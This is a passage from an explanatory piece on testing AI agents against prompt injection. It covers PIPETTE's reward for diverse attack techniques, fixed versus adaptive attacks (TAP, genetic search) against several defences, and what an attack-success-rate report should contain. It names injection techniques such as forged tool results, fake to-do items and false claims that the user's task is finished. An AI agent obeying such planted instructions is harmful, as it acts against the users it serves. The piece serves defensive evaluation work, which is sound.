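He and colleagues think that RL-Hammer and PISmith kept reusing a few techniques, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. Both programs have a mechanism meant to encourage variety, but it responds to differences in wording, which an attacker can produce by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PIPETTE tries to measure the technique instead. An LLM describes how each successful payload redirects the agent, and an algorithm reduces these descriptions to a short list of recurring techniques. Another LLM rates how fully the list explains a new payload, on a scale that the program converts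 to 0–1. The attacker then earns a bonus:

```
bonus = success × (1 - how fully known techniques explain the payload)
```

Here *success* is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. An attack that fails scores 0 even if the trick is new, and a reworded version of an old trick scores almost 0.

By this measure, the techniques RL-Hammer found on Qwen3-4B scored only about 0.20 for explaining unseen attacks with forged conversation turns, while PIPETTE's scored about 0.60. The researchers have not checked the rating against human judgement, and they don't claim that a lack of variety is the only cause of the differences. PIPETTE's larger collection may also have helped.

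A tester can apply the idea without the algorithm by grouping payloads by how they work and averaging the ASR across groups. Suppose a collection has 900 payloads with a claim that the task is finished, 90 with a fake to-do list item, and 10 with a forged tool result. If the agent resists all of the first group and half of each of the others, its ASR is 5%. The average over the three techniques is 33%, which better indicates what an attacker who tries all three could do. The public competition also had repeated payloads, including a group of 63 nearly identical ones from a single participant that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

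### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The same paper shows how much a test can miss if its attacks don't adapt to the agent. It compares five fixed attacks with two adaptive ones, TAP and a genetic search. In both adaptive attacks, an LLM rewrites the payload after each failure, for up to about 250 attempts, and another LLM scores how close the agent came to obeying.

| Model and defence | Fixed attacks, average | TAP | Genetic search |
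|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 13.5% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIPETTE | 0.4% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 17.7% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 0.5% | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% |

SecOPD (another training method) and PIPETTE defend equally well against fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks, which use a genetic search, succeed six times as often against SecOPD as against PIPETTE. The fixed and adaptive columns are not strictly comparable, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 combinations and the adaptive attacks on the 40 difficult ones, but both defences faced the same tests.

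An adaptive attack can be weaker than a fixed one. On the undefended Llama model, TAP did worse than the average fixed attack, perhaps because the model writing its payloads had only 4 billion parameters. A good test therefore includes both the best known fixed payloads and an adaptive search, with a capable model and a stated budget for the search. The low rates for PIPETTE also depend on TAP's small payload writer, and the search used no instructions written to defeat PIPETTE.

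PIPETTE's training teaches the agent to check, before each action, whether the last tool result tries to redirect it and whether the planned action serves the user's request. For each token the agent writes, the training also compares two probabilities:

```
token reward = log( P(token | told to ignore the payload) / P(token | told to obey it) )
```

This training rewards the parts of an answer that fit the user's task, so the agent has less reason to give up whenever a tool result looks suspicious. Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of clean AgentDojo tasks before the training and 65.0% after it. SFT on RL-Hammer's payloads cut Llama's utility from 40.2% to 15.5%, so that model's ASR may be low partly because it carries out few tasks of any kind. All of these attacks plant instructions, so the results don't measure how well agents resist false data.

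### What a report must state

A reader can't interpret an ASR without knowing how the tester obtained it. For the office assistant, the report could contain these entries:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Harness | Name and version, system prompt, step and spending limits, and how many runs hit each limit |
| Formats | Free text, JSON, YAML and HTML, with an example of each as the model received it |
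| Surfaces | Email body in the full plan, the others in a smaller one, and how often the agent read the payload in each |
| Tasks | The 30 requests, where they came from, and utility with and without an attack |
| Attacks | The number of payloads and of distinct techniques, and whether the attacker could adapt |
| Attempts | The ASR after one attempt and after the full budget, with the size of the budget |
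| Scoring | The conditions that code checked, and any judge's agreement with human reviewers |
| Intervals | A 95% interval for every rate, allowing for repeated use of the same tasks |
| Domains | The ASR for each kind of task, beside the average |

The last row can change the decision. If 36 of the 720 attacks succeed, the average ASR is 5%, which a company might accept. But if five of the 30 tasks involve following a README and all 36 successes occur in those five, the ASR is 30% for them and zero for the other 25. The company could then let the assistant handle email and require a person to approve every setup step.
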